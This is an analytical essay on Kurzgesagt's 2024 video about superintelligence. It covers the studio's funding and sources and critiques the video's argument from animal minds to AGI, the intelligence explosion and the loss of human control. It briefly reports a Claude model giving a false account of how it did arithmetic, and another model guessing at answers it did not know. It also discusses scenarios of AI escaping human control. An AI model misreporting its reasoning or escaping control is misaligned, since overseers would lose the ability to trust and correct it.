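# Kurzgesagt's video "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?" and the popular case for superintelligence risk

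## The video, its makers and its funding

*A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* is an animated video about the future of artificial intelligence that the German studio Kurzgesagt released on its YouTube channel on 6 August 2024. In about fifteen minutes, the narrator, Steve Taylor, goes from the first animal brains to chess computers and ChatGPT, then to machines that might outthink humanity and be impossible for it to stop. Researchers had made this argument in books and papers for decades before Kurzgesagt presented it to a mass audience.

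A few terms recur throughout. *Narrow AI* is AI that is good at one task or a few, such as chess. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can learn and do most or all mental tasks that humans can. A *superintelligence* would be an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field. An *intelligence explosion* is the supposed route from AGI to superintelligence, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which yields better AI at growing speed. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule an AI system. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Taylor never uses the word "alignment", but the video's ending depends on the idea. A superintelligence might bring "unimaginable wealth and happiness" or might end civilisation, depending largely on its goals.

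Taylor introduces superintelligence as the subject in the opening lines, then turns to the evolution of intelligence and reaches early AI at around 3:30. "Rise of the self-learning machines" starts at 5:38, "General AI" at 8:40 and "Intelligence explosion" at 12:27. The argument ends at about 14:50, so superintelligence gets less than two and a half minutes.

The rest of the video is advertising. Brilliant, a company that sells interactive online courses, sponsored it, and Taylor goes straight from the last line of the argument ("we are running towards it") to telling viewers they still have plenty of time to prepare if they learn on Brilliant. The listed length is 16:43, but another copy runs past 18 minutes because it includes a segment for the studio's own shop. The shop was selling a "survival kit for the future" containing three odd socks, a shirt, a towel, a poster and a notebook that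 Taylor describes as "100% AI-proof". The studio presumably cut this segment once the limited stock had sold out. Its jokes clash with the script, in which Taylor has just told viewers that humanity is not ready for what comes next.

Philipp Dettmer founded Kurzgesagt (German for "in a nutshell") as a spare-time project in Munich in 2013, shortly after finishing a degree there. According to the studio's *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs* (2023), the channel cost its makers money until it broke even in 2015, when they hired their first full-time staff and set up a company. By the channel's tenth year, the team had about seventy people. The English channel had about 25.8 million subscribers in 2026, and sister channels carry the videos in eight other languages. The studio says on its page *A little about us* that it aims to encourage "a science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview".

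### How the studio checks a script

According to *Our video process*, Kurzgesagt's staff start with books and research papers, consult experts in the field, and go through about a dozen drafts. They then publish a list of sources. For the AI video, the list is a web page with roughly a hundred entries. Kurzgesagt quotes the script passage by passage and puts references under each passage, usually with an excerpt from the work.

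The script on that page is a slightly different, earlier version of the one Taylor reads. Its passage on how AGI might arrive ends with "The scary thing is this could happen suddenly." The finished video omits that sentence and adds a new one, "This is all speculative," after Taylor guesses at how long an intelligence explosion might take. Both changes make the script more cautious. It is not known whether a reviewer asked for them.

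The studio thanks three experts for feedback. Jonathan Richard Schwarz was a research fellow in foundational AI at Harvard University. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The studio lists Robert Miles as a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Nottingham, but he is better known for his YouTube videos about AI safety. Kokotajlo and Miles have both spent years on the dangers of advanced AI, so they were well placed to catch careless statements about how an intelligence explosion might work, but less likely to object that the whole idea is mistaken. The acknowledgement does not show how much of the feedback the studio used or whether the three approved the final script.

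In the summary of its video *Behind the Lies*, Kurzgesagt admits to "lying in each and every video", by which it means deliberately leaving out complexity so that people keep watching. In the AI video, Taylor introduces the passage on neural networks by warning that "we're massively oversimplifying here".

Kurzgesagt has a better record of correcting mistakes than most channels, though it did so under some pressure. On 3 March 2019, according to Know Your Meme's *Kurzgesagt in a Nutshell*, the studio released "Can You Trust Kurzgesagt Videos?", in which it conceded that experts had not always checked its earlier scripts. It also announced that it was deleting two videos from 2015, one about the European refugee crisis and the other titled "Addiction". "Addiction" was still the channel's most popular video in May 2018, with more than 16 million views. Critics had accused it of misrepresenting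 the Rat Park experiments, a contested series of studies on drug use in rats, and the studio accepted that it had presented one theory as fact. The studio said it had built each video around a single view. The YouTube channel Coffee Break then accused Kurzgesagt of rushing out the confession to get ahead of a critical video.

In a more recent case, around the time of the AI video, Kurzgesagt published a video in July 2024 on why exercise does little for weight loss, and viewers complained that it was too simple. The studio consulted more experts and released *We Need to Rethink Exercise (Updated Version)* (2024) on 12 September, with a list of the changes on its source page. Its willingness to redo a finished film within about two months is some reason to trust it to correct factual errors. This is less help with a forecast, which nobody can show to be wrong on the day it comes out.

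### Open Philanthropy's contracts

Brilliant bought an advertisement, which Kurzgesagt distinguishes from the support of its larger backers on its page for prospective sponsors, *Let's create together!*. A company with a product can book a "sponsored endcard", while an organisation that wants to draw attention to a topic can cover the production costs of a whole video and be credited as its sponsor.

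The partners on that page include Open Philanthropy, an American funder that has worked mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that helped to start Open Philanthropy, notes that Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and reported that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

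Open Philanthropy has published three contracts with the studio:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 over two years | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future; translation of existing videos |
| March 2022 | €2,658,344 | Short videos for platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some of them on the same themes |
| May 2023 | €1,600,000 | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future |

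Together they come to about €6.7 million. (Some accounts put the 2022 contract at €2.97 million, which is the dollar amount with the wrong currency sign.)

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Concern for the long-run future is common in the movement. Those who share it argue that far more people may live in the coming centuries than are alive today, so it matters enormously to prevent a catastrophe that would wipe out or permanently cripple humanity. Many of them count advanced AI among the most likely causes of such a catastrophe.

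On its page for the first contract, *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*, Open Philanthropy describes the purpose as supporting videos on topics "relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future". The second page, *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* (2022), repeats the phrase but applies it only to some of the content. Open Philanthropy is more explicit about its motive for the third contract, which it files under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", a recruiting goal distinct from teaching science. None of the three pages mentions AI by name, and the studio has not stated whether contract money paid for the AI video.

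No later contract has been found, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the funder says on all three pages that it does not usually publish contractor agreements.

### The charge of bias and the studio's reply

In December 2022 the YouTube channel thehatedone released a video titled *How Kurzgesagt Cooks Propaganda For Billionaires*. Its maker estimated that Kurzgesagt had taken $7 million from billionaires' funds and $3.5 million from supporters on Patreon, where fans pay creators regularly, and concluded that billionaires had in effect bought the studio. The $7 million looks somewhat high. The video's description links to the first two Open Philanthropy contracts and a $570,000 grant from the Gates Foundation. These add up to about $6.2 million, so the rest would have to come from smaller grants or generous rounding. Still, the order of magnitude is right, and a third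 Open Philanthropy contract followed within months.

The Gates grant is also the clearest case of a funder promoting a message. The Gates Foundation states on its page for the 2015 award that the purpose was "to advocate and communicate" for more and better funding of global health research.

Kurzgesagt answered in January 2023 that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 came from viewers, through its shop, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24% came from sponsorships and grants of every kind. The critic had compared foundation money with Patreon income alone, while the studio counted Patreon together with shop sales and advertising, which viewers generate but advertisers pay for. The three-year average also makes the studio look slightly less dependent on foundations, since its first Open Philanthropy contract dates from the end of 2021, and the share for 2022 alone may well have been higher.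 Even so, if the figures are right, foundations supplied less than a quarter of the studio's income over those years, and losing that money would have hurt the studio but probably not have closed it.

The studio also stated that its own staff do all the research and that every deal it signs rules out editorial influence by the sponsor. In the source list for the AI video, Kurzgesagt writes that "Open Philanthropy had no influence on the content and messages of this video." It also discloses that Open Philanthropy supports several organisations whose work the studio cites: OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Epoch AI. The studio marks each of the references concerned, and even marks Kokotajlo's employer.

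This is more disclosure than most YouTube channels offer, but a viewer has to look for it. The studio names Brilliant and thanks its Patreon supporters in the video's description, but names Open Philanthropy only in the linked source list. Taylor does not mention the funder.

Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy changed the script, and the studio's denial is specific enough that a leaked email could disprove it. But all three contracts are about topics, and a funder who pays for a topic has no need to edit the script. In its pitch to sponsors, the studio recommends a Kurzgesagt video as "an engaging and powerful tool" for raising awareness of an issue. Dettmer's team might have made this video anyway, and the funder may have chosen them because they already thought alike. The essay *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind 'Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'* lends this some support.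 It praised the studio's research but found that its videos consistently favored market-based solutions. The essay appeared in December 2021, the month of the first contract, so Open Philanthropy's money had not caused any slant it identified.

The references raise a similar difficulty. Only seven of the hundred or so entries on the source list carry the Open Philanthropy mark, but they are unevenly spread. Two of the four entries under the passages on self-improving AI and the intelligence explosion, the most speculative part of the script, come from organisations that Open Philanthropy supports. This too has an innocent explanation. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early research on AI risk, so anyone who looks for literature on an intelligence explosion will soon find work by its grantees. A promise not to interfere with the script does not prevent this kind of influence, which began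 years before Kurzgesagt wrote it.

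## From animal brains to general AI: the first half of the argument

Taylor presents the steps leading to the intelligence explosion as a history, first of animals and then of machines. The steps also form an argument, in which AI is retracing the path that led from flatworms to people. Each step depends on a premise that he mostly leaves unstated.

| Step in the video | What has to be true |
|---|---|
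| Intelligence is power | Brainpower explains human dominance better than numbers or inherited know-how |
| Evolution mostly produced narrow intelligence | Most animals have separate skills for separate tasks, because a general mind costs too much energy |
| Humans became general and took over | Generality made the difference |
| AI has gone from "flatworm" programs to ChatGPT | Machines are moving along the same scale, from narrow to general |
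| AGI could come next | More computing power and money will take AI the rest of the way |

### Animal minds

Intelligence helps explain human dominance, but one clever person achieves little alone. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, people of fairly modest intelligence who invent and copy over many generations can produce things that no single genius could. For example, bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, so cooks have to leach and toast it at length. Small amounts of the poison do serious harm over the years but have no taste, so a clever cook who skipped these steps would notice nothing wrong.

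Taylor partly makes this point himself when he says that "knowledge builds on knowledge". This means a machine cleverer than any one person would not automatically have humanity's power. But a language model starts with much of what humanity has written down, which no nonhuman animal does.

The energy argument for narrow minds is plausible. Kurzgesagt cites a 2006 paper on the metabolic cost of brains, according to which resting brain tissue uses nearly ten times as much energy by weight as several other tissues. In the source list, Kurzgesagt makes a stronger claim than in the narration, writing without qualification that "Humans have general intelligence, while animals do not".

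That line is stronger than its reference supports. If animals have general intelligence, an individual that does well on one kind of test should tend to do well on others. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, tested this by pooling 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities. The average correlation was r = 0.185, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that two abilities share about 3.4% of their variation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.087 to 0.287, so the link is weak but probably not zero. Poirier and colleagues call this "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals.

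Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) write in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for about half of the variation in human test performance. For a rough comparison, if ten tests all correlated at 0.185, one factor would account for (1 + 9 × 0.185) / 10, or about 27%, of the variation, against 10% if the tests were unrelated. So the difference between humans and other animals looks real, but it is one of degree. Noise in animal experiments also lowers the correlations. Flaim and Blaisdell, whose pigeon study appeared three months after the video, note that mice and some birds also show a factor resembling *g*, and *The evolution of general intelligence* treats general intelligence in other animals as established.

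A deeper problem with using r = 0.185 here is that a correlation describes differences within a population. If every member of a species could solve every puzzle equally well, there would be no differences to correlate, and the species would show no *g*. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures two things in each individual. *Capability* reflects how much an agent can solve as tasks get harder. *Generality* is high when the agent solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. An agent can be more general than another but less capable, as one human was compared with a computer program on letter-series puzzles. On another set of tests, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. Taylor's single ladder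 from flatworm to human cannot represent these differences.

### Does evolution tell us anything about engineering?

Taylor does not spell out the best part of the analogy. Natural selection produced human intelligence by keeping small changes that worked, without anyone understanding the result. Engineers who train AI also keep small changes that work, so they may not need a theory of intelligence to build it.

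The comparison is a much worse guide to order or timing. Taylor likens the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 to a bee. That computer, IBM's Deep Blue, could evaluate 200 million positions a second but could not fly or forage, skills that appeared early in evolution, long before chess. Machines have often acquired abilities in the opposite order. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. ChatGPT was already writing essays, but the respondents expected a machine that could install the wiring in a new house to be 17 years away. The half a billion years between the first brains and ours are no guide to how long engineers will need. Humans are also the only case of the jump that Taylor describes, so we cannot tell from evolution whether it was likely.

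Another difference is that an animal has to find the food that runs its brain, while an AI company can buy electricity and recover the cost from customers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that when resources are limited and many different tasks are equally likely, an agent does best by being both general and capable. Most animals live in a niche where a few tasks matter far more than the rest. A chatbot company has millions of customers who might ask for anything, which is closer to the theory's assumption of many equally likely tasks. This argument doesn't depend on claims about flatworms, and it gives a better reason than Taylor's to expect AI to become more general.

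### How the machines learn

Most of Taylor's dates for AI are correct. He says AI began recommending YouTube videos in 2011, but Kurzgesagt cites a Google paper from 2010 that describes the recommendation system already in use. The 97% he gives for Facebook's face recognition in 2014 comes from a test of whether two photographs show the same person, which is easier than identifying a stranger. AlphaZero did overtake the specialist chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, but it trained by playing against itself on thousands of specialised chips.

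Taylor makes one mistake that affects the argument, which is to group the machine that read handwritten numbers in 1989 with systems that worked only because humans broke problems into chunks. The paper that Kurzgesagt cites for this machine describes a neural network that learned the whole task from examples of zip codes. Self-learning machines were therefore decades old by the 2010s. As Taylor goes on to say, the main change was more data and computing power.

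He then says that machine learning allows algorithms to "write their own code and improve themselves". This is wrong if taken literally. Training changes numbers, called *weights*, inside a program that people wrote.

A network with one weight, *w*, can estimate a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by *w*. If *w* starts at 3 and the first example is a 2 km ride that cost €10, the network estimates €6, which is €4 too low. The training program then raises *w* by a small step proportional to the error and the distance, here 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. This brings *w* to 3.8 and the estimate to €7.60. A second step adds 0.1 × 2.4 × 2 = 0.48 to *w*, which brings the estimate to €8.56. After enough steps *w* settles near 5, while the instruction "multiply the distance by *w*" stays the same throughout.

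A large language model has billions of weights and predicts text instead of fares. As Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training program compares that prediction with the actual next token, then sends the error back through the network to adjust the weights. Taylor's phrase is partly right, since nobody chooses the final weights and they determine what the system can do. But it could mislead viewers when he gets to self-improving AI, because it suggests that software already rewrites itself during ordinary training.

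### The black box

Taylor's claim that "we don't exactly know how they do it" is better supported. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but a list of billions of numbers does not explain why the network gave a particular answer. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, describes a system that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, apparently by checking for snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. This was less accidental than Fjelland makes it sound, because the researchers had deliberately picked photographs that would teach the system this bad rule. They wanted to test whether a tool for explaining the system's decisions would help people notice the problem.

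Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, has since explained a small part of it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

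*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examined whether language models keep grammar separate from reasoning, as the human brain does. The paper compared which parts of five models handle each of ten tasks. It found little overlap between the parts used for grammar and those used for other tasks, but also little overlap among the grammar tasks themselves, so it did not find a single "language area".

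Researchers can now explain some of a model's answers and sometimes catch it giving a false account of how it reached them, but they cannot yet do this routinely for whatever a user asks. Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and only 20% of respondents gave it better than even odds. For now, Taylor's claim is mostly right but needs qualifying.

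### Was ChatGPT narrow, and did it understand?

Taylor says that ChatGPT is far broader than any system of a few years before and handles language better than most people. A minute later he says that its intelligence "remains narrow" and that it "doesn't understand what it's writing". Calling it narrow was already doubtful in August 2024. ChatGPT could translate, summarise and help with maths, so it was not narrow in the way a chess computer is, although it was not an AGI either. Taylor classes AI only as narrow or general, but ChatGPT belonged in a third category.

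Kurzgesagt gives two sources for the passage, and neither supports a claim as strong as the narration's. Mahowald and colleagues separate *formal* competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from *functional* competence (using language to reason and get things done). They base this on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process language show little activity when people do arithmetic or follow a logical argument, and some patients who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess. Fluent writing is therefore poor evidence of thought. In their tests, models were close to human level in formal English but "patchy" in functional competence, where results varied by task. The models therefore showed some ability to reason, and Mahowald and colleagues also accept that models pick up various non-linguistic abilities from text.

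The second source is a 2023 article by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who called the models' reasoning "superficial at the moment" and doubted that they alone would lead to "true AI". But he thought they might be one ingredient of it, and found it striking that they could do anything beyond producing natural text.

By late 2026, "narrow" no longer accurately describes the leading models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Models still fail in odd ways. The testing firm Artificial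 Analysis reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know.

Whether such a system understands anything depends on what "understand" means. If it means using ideas correctly on new problems, today's models plainly do a good deal of it, though unevenly. If it means having an inner experience of meaning, neither of the studio's sources tested for that, and Taylor had no basis for ruling it out so flatly.

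### When AGI might arrive

Taylor argues that people will get from today's AI to AGI because AI will become more powerful "simply by building faster computers and pouring more money into AI training". The OpenAI article that Kurzgesagt cites for this lists algorithms and data alongside computing power. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought that a slower fall in computing costs would have held AI back more than a cut in any other input, but that all the inputs had mattered. Mahowald and colleagues found that scaling up language models improved their grammar much more reliably than their reasoning, and that developers had turned to more specialised training. Money also buys much of this, so Taylor is broadly right, but it takes a lot more research than "simply" suggests.

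He then says that most AI researchers expect AGI this century, "maybe already in a few years". For this claim, Kurzgesagt cites two surveys, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). The source list omits the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, with 2,778 respondents, although it came out seven months before the video.

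| Survey | Asked in | What AI would be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid human tasks, using many narrow systems | about 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid human tasks, using one broad system | about 2051 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
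| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans | 2116 |

The studio quotes the 25-year figure from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, shown in the first row. That figure is a forecast for narrow systems working collectively, not AGI. The relevant figure is 32.5 years, which still falls well within the century. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave an answer that amounted to "never" for at least one scenario.

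The omitted survey would have given Taylor an earlier date but also a bigger problem, because its answers were inconsistent. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents put the second milestone 69 years after the first, beyond the end of this century. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Wording also affected the answers, since people asked to name a year for a given probability put the first milestone 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, so the results may also lean towards people with strong views. "Most AI researchers" is a fair summary of the answers about tasks, but it makes the profession sound far more settled than it was.

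Kurzgesagt's source list also includes a dissenter whom Taylor leaves out. Fjelland, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argues that AGI is impossible in principle. Much human knowledge is tacit, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and people acquire it by having a body and growing up in a culture. Fjelland concedes that the Go program AlphaGo learned something like tacit knowledge, but only in the tidy world of a board game. Fjelland also argues that computers cannot grasp cause and effect because they cannot intervene in the world and see what happens.

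Later evidence counts against that last claim. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments on eight AI research tasks and draw conclusions from the results, and it used computing power more efficiently than the best human experts. Fjelland could reply that the model still had no childhood, but that is an argument about whether a machine can be intelligent in a human way, and the video is about what a machine could do. Taylor could still have mentioned Fjelland's view in a sentence, since viewers would otherwise think that researchers disagree only about when general AI will arrive.

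Forecasts made in 2026 are even further apart. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates are based on the assumption that this happens this century, so they cannot confirm Taylor's claim that it will.

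The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The group is small, and its members have long expected rapid progress.

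The larger panel may not be the more reliable guide, however. It answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and AI researchers have a poor record of predicting such results. In 2023, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem like Navier–Stokes, but it took less than three. An error that large is a good reason to take early dates seriously for work done on a computer, though it is much weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do physical work such as wiring a house.

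## From copied AGIs to loss of control: the second half of the argument

Taylor's argument has three steps after AGI. Copies of the AGI could do more research than all living scientists, their work on AI might set off an intelligence explosion, and the resulting superintelligence might end human control of the planet. Kurzgesagt gives references for the first two steps but none for the third.

### A million copies

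Taylor asks viewers to imagine an AGI "copied a million times", with each copy working day and night and thinking ten times faster than a human. He mentions that the world has 8 million scientists but leaves the sum to the viewer. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so the copies would do the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × 168/40 = 42,000,000 full-time researchers.

Kurzgesagt takes the number of human researchers from UNESCO, which counted 8.854 million in 2018, also in full-time equivalents. The copies would supply nearly five times as much research labour as humanity if each were as good as an average scientist.

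Kurzgesagt gives no reference for the tenfold speed. A chatbot writes an essay faster than a person, but a scientist spends much of the day on things other than writing. Taylor also names the wrong limit when he says that people could copy AGIs endlessly with "enough storage". Storage can hold the copies, but running them takes processors and electricity. The video's source list includes a 2023 estimate that ChatGPT alone needed almost 29,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, at a cost of about $694,000 a day.

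Experiments need chips too. In the TasteVal study of AI-designed experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn paid an average of $282 for each attempt by the best model. Up to $100 of that went on the single advanced GPU that ran the experiments. A large company could afford a million simultaneous attempts, at about $282 million, but the experiments alone would require a million of these GPUs.

Some experiments can't be sped up, even with more money. If researchers spend half their working time waiting for results, thinking ten times faster cuts the time for a project from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The million copies then do the work of about 7.6 million people, fewer than UNESCO counted, instead of 42 million. Taylor's examples of what the copies might achieve include explaining dark energy and curing cancer, which depend on telescopes and clinical trials.

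The nearest real case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which used about 10,000 agents, or 1% of Taylor's million. In 88 hours they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person about 420 years full-time, without allowing for faster thinking. So a large group of AI agents can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for generations. But mathematics is about as favourable a subject as the copies could have, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof.

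### Who would control them?

Before he discusses loss of control, Taylor worries that people will misuse the machines they do control. They might use AGI to fly armed drones, to design social media so addictive that users starve, or to engineer a virus that kills only people with green eyes. Kurzgesagt's source list has no entry for this passage. The virus is an odd example, since eye colour depends on many genes and would make a poor target. An ordinary deadly virus would be easier to make and harmful enough to illustrate the danger.

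Taylor also asks whether whoever controls the AGI would "suddenly own the economy". Kurzgesagt's source here is a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who modelled what happens if information technology can replace ever more human labour. In the passage Kurzgesagt quotes, nearly all income ends up with the owners of capital. Workers are still well paid, but their share of output falls towards zero. Nordhaus leaves the distribution to "politics, tax and benefit systems" and does not say that one company would own everything. Kurzgesagt does not mention that Nordhaus also tested whether the economy was approaching such a takeoff and concluded that it was not near.

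The word "suddenly" is the doubtful part. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will put everyone out of work at once. A firm with the first AGI would still have to find customers, win their trust and, in many industries, satisfy regulators, while its competitors caught up. Even so, it could become extremely rich and powerful.

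### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", a phrase the video's title echoes. Good added the condition, which Taylor leaves out, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

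Good was too quick to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once AI could design better AI, because the outcome depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose an AI designs a successor that is 10% more capable. If every later generation also adds 10%, the system is more than a thousand times as capable after 73 generations. If each gain is only half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

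Kurzgesagt's references mostly assume the explosive kind. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a system that "gets better at getting better" and in theory escapes diminishing returns. The studio took this from a 2015 paper about the limits of such systems. In the longer preprint behind it, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy accepts that computation has upper limits but thinks we are probably very far from them. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he concluded that a runaway process might not happen, but leaned towards thinking it would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, says in its FAQ, which is on the source list, that a self-improving machine would "quickly" become vastly more intelligent than any human.

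In another of the references, Gopal Sarma distinguishes a *hard takeoff*, which lasts minutes, hours or days, from a *soft takeoff*, which may last many months or years and may give people a chance to intervene. Taylor's guesses are months, years or decades. Even months would be closer to a soft takeoff by Sarma's definition, but Taylor doesn't mention a chance to intervene.

The studio toned this passage down more than any other between the script on the source list and the finished video.

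| | Earlier script | Finished narration |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | "could happen suddenly" | Omitted |
| How AI improves | AGI uses its intelligence "to make itself more intelligent" | AI does AI research, which produces better AI; direct self-improvement "may even be possible" |
| Likelihood | Some researchers fear it "may be inevitable" | "Inevitable" omitted |
| Speed | Months, years or decades | The same, followed by "This is all speculative" |

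Taylor's narration is bolder than the earlier script in one respect. The script only raises the question of whether an AGI could improve itself, while Taylor says progress "should speed up a lot" once AI can do AI research. This is a better claim because it doesn't require a machine that rewrites its own mind, and because researchers can check it.

### Thorstad's objections

Kurzgesagt cites no critic of the intelligence explosion, although a detailed critique had appeared three months before the video. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence but argues against the explosion that is supposed to follow. Most defenders of the hypothesis have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine takes 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent, but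 after 17.9 months it is already a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and its intelligence heads towards infinity as month 18 nears. Thorstad argues that such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that four things are likely to slow growth.

Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving only because companies put in more money and people.

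Bottlenecks also limit how much progress can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Physical limits are a further constraint, since chips need energy, factories and materials, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's fourth point is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

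This last argument is weaker than it looks, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs improved steadily in Elo points, but a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so steady gains in points make the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the general point that growth can look explosive on one measure of intelligence and ordinary on another. This is a problem for both sides, since it also leaves "a thousand times more intelligent" without a clear meaning.

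Productivity in chip research fell eighteenfold, yet progress held up for four decades because the number of researchers rose to match. If better AI means more and better AI researchers, research effort grows as the problems get harder. Thorstad is right that copying researchers does not make the remaining problems easier, but the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. His historical cases cannot settle that, because none of those industries could create more researchers by copying them.

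*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to such criticisms co-written by the researcher Tom Davidson, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Taylor moves between the two without distinguishing them. The claim that AI research will speed up "a lot" is modest, but a machine to which we would be "as laughably stupid" as squirrels are to us would require the kind of growth that Thorstad doubts.

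### What happened in 2026

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small team spent 11 weeks analysing internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

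The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for Thorstad's argument, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

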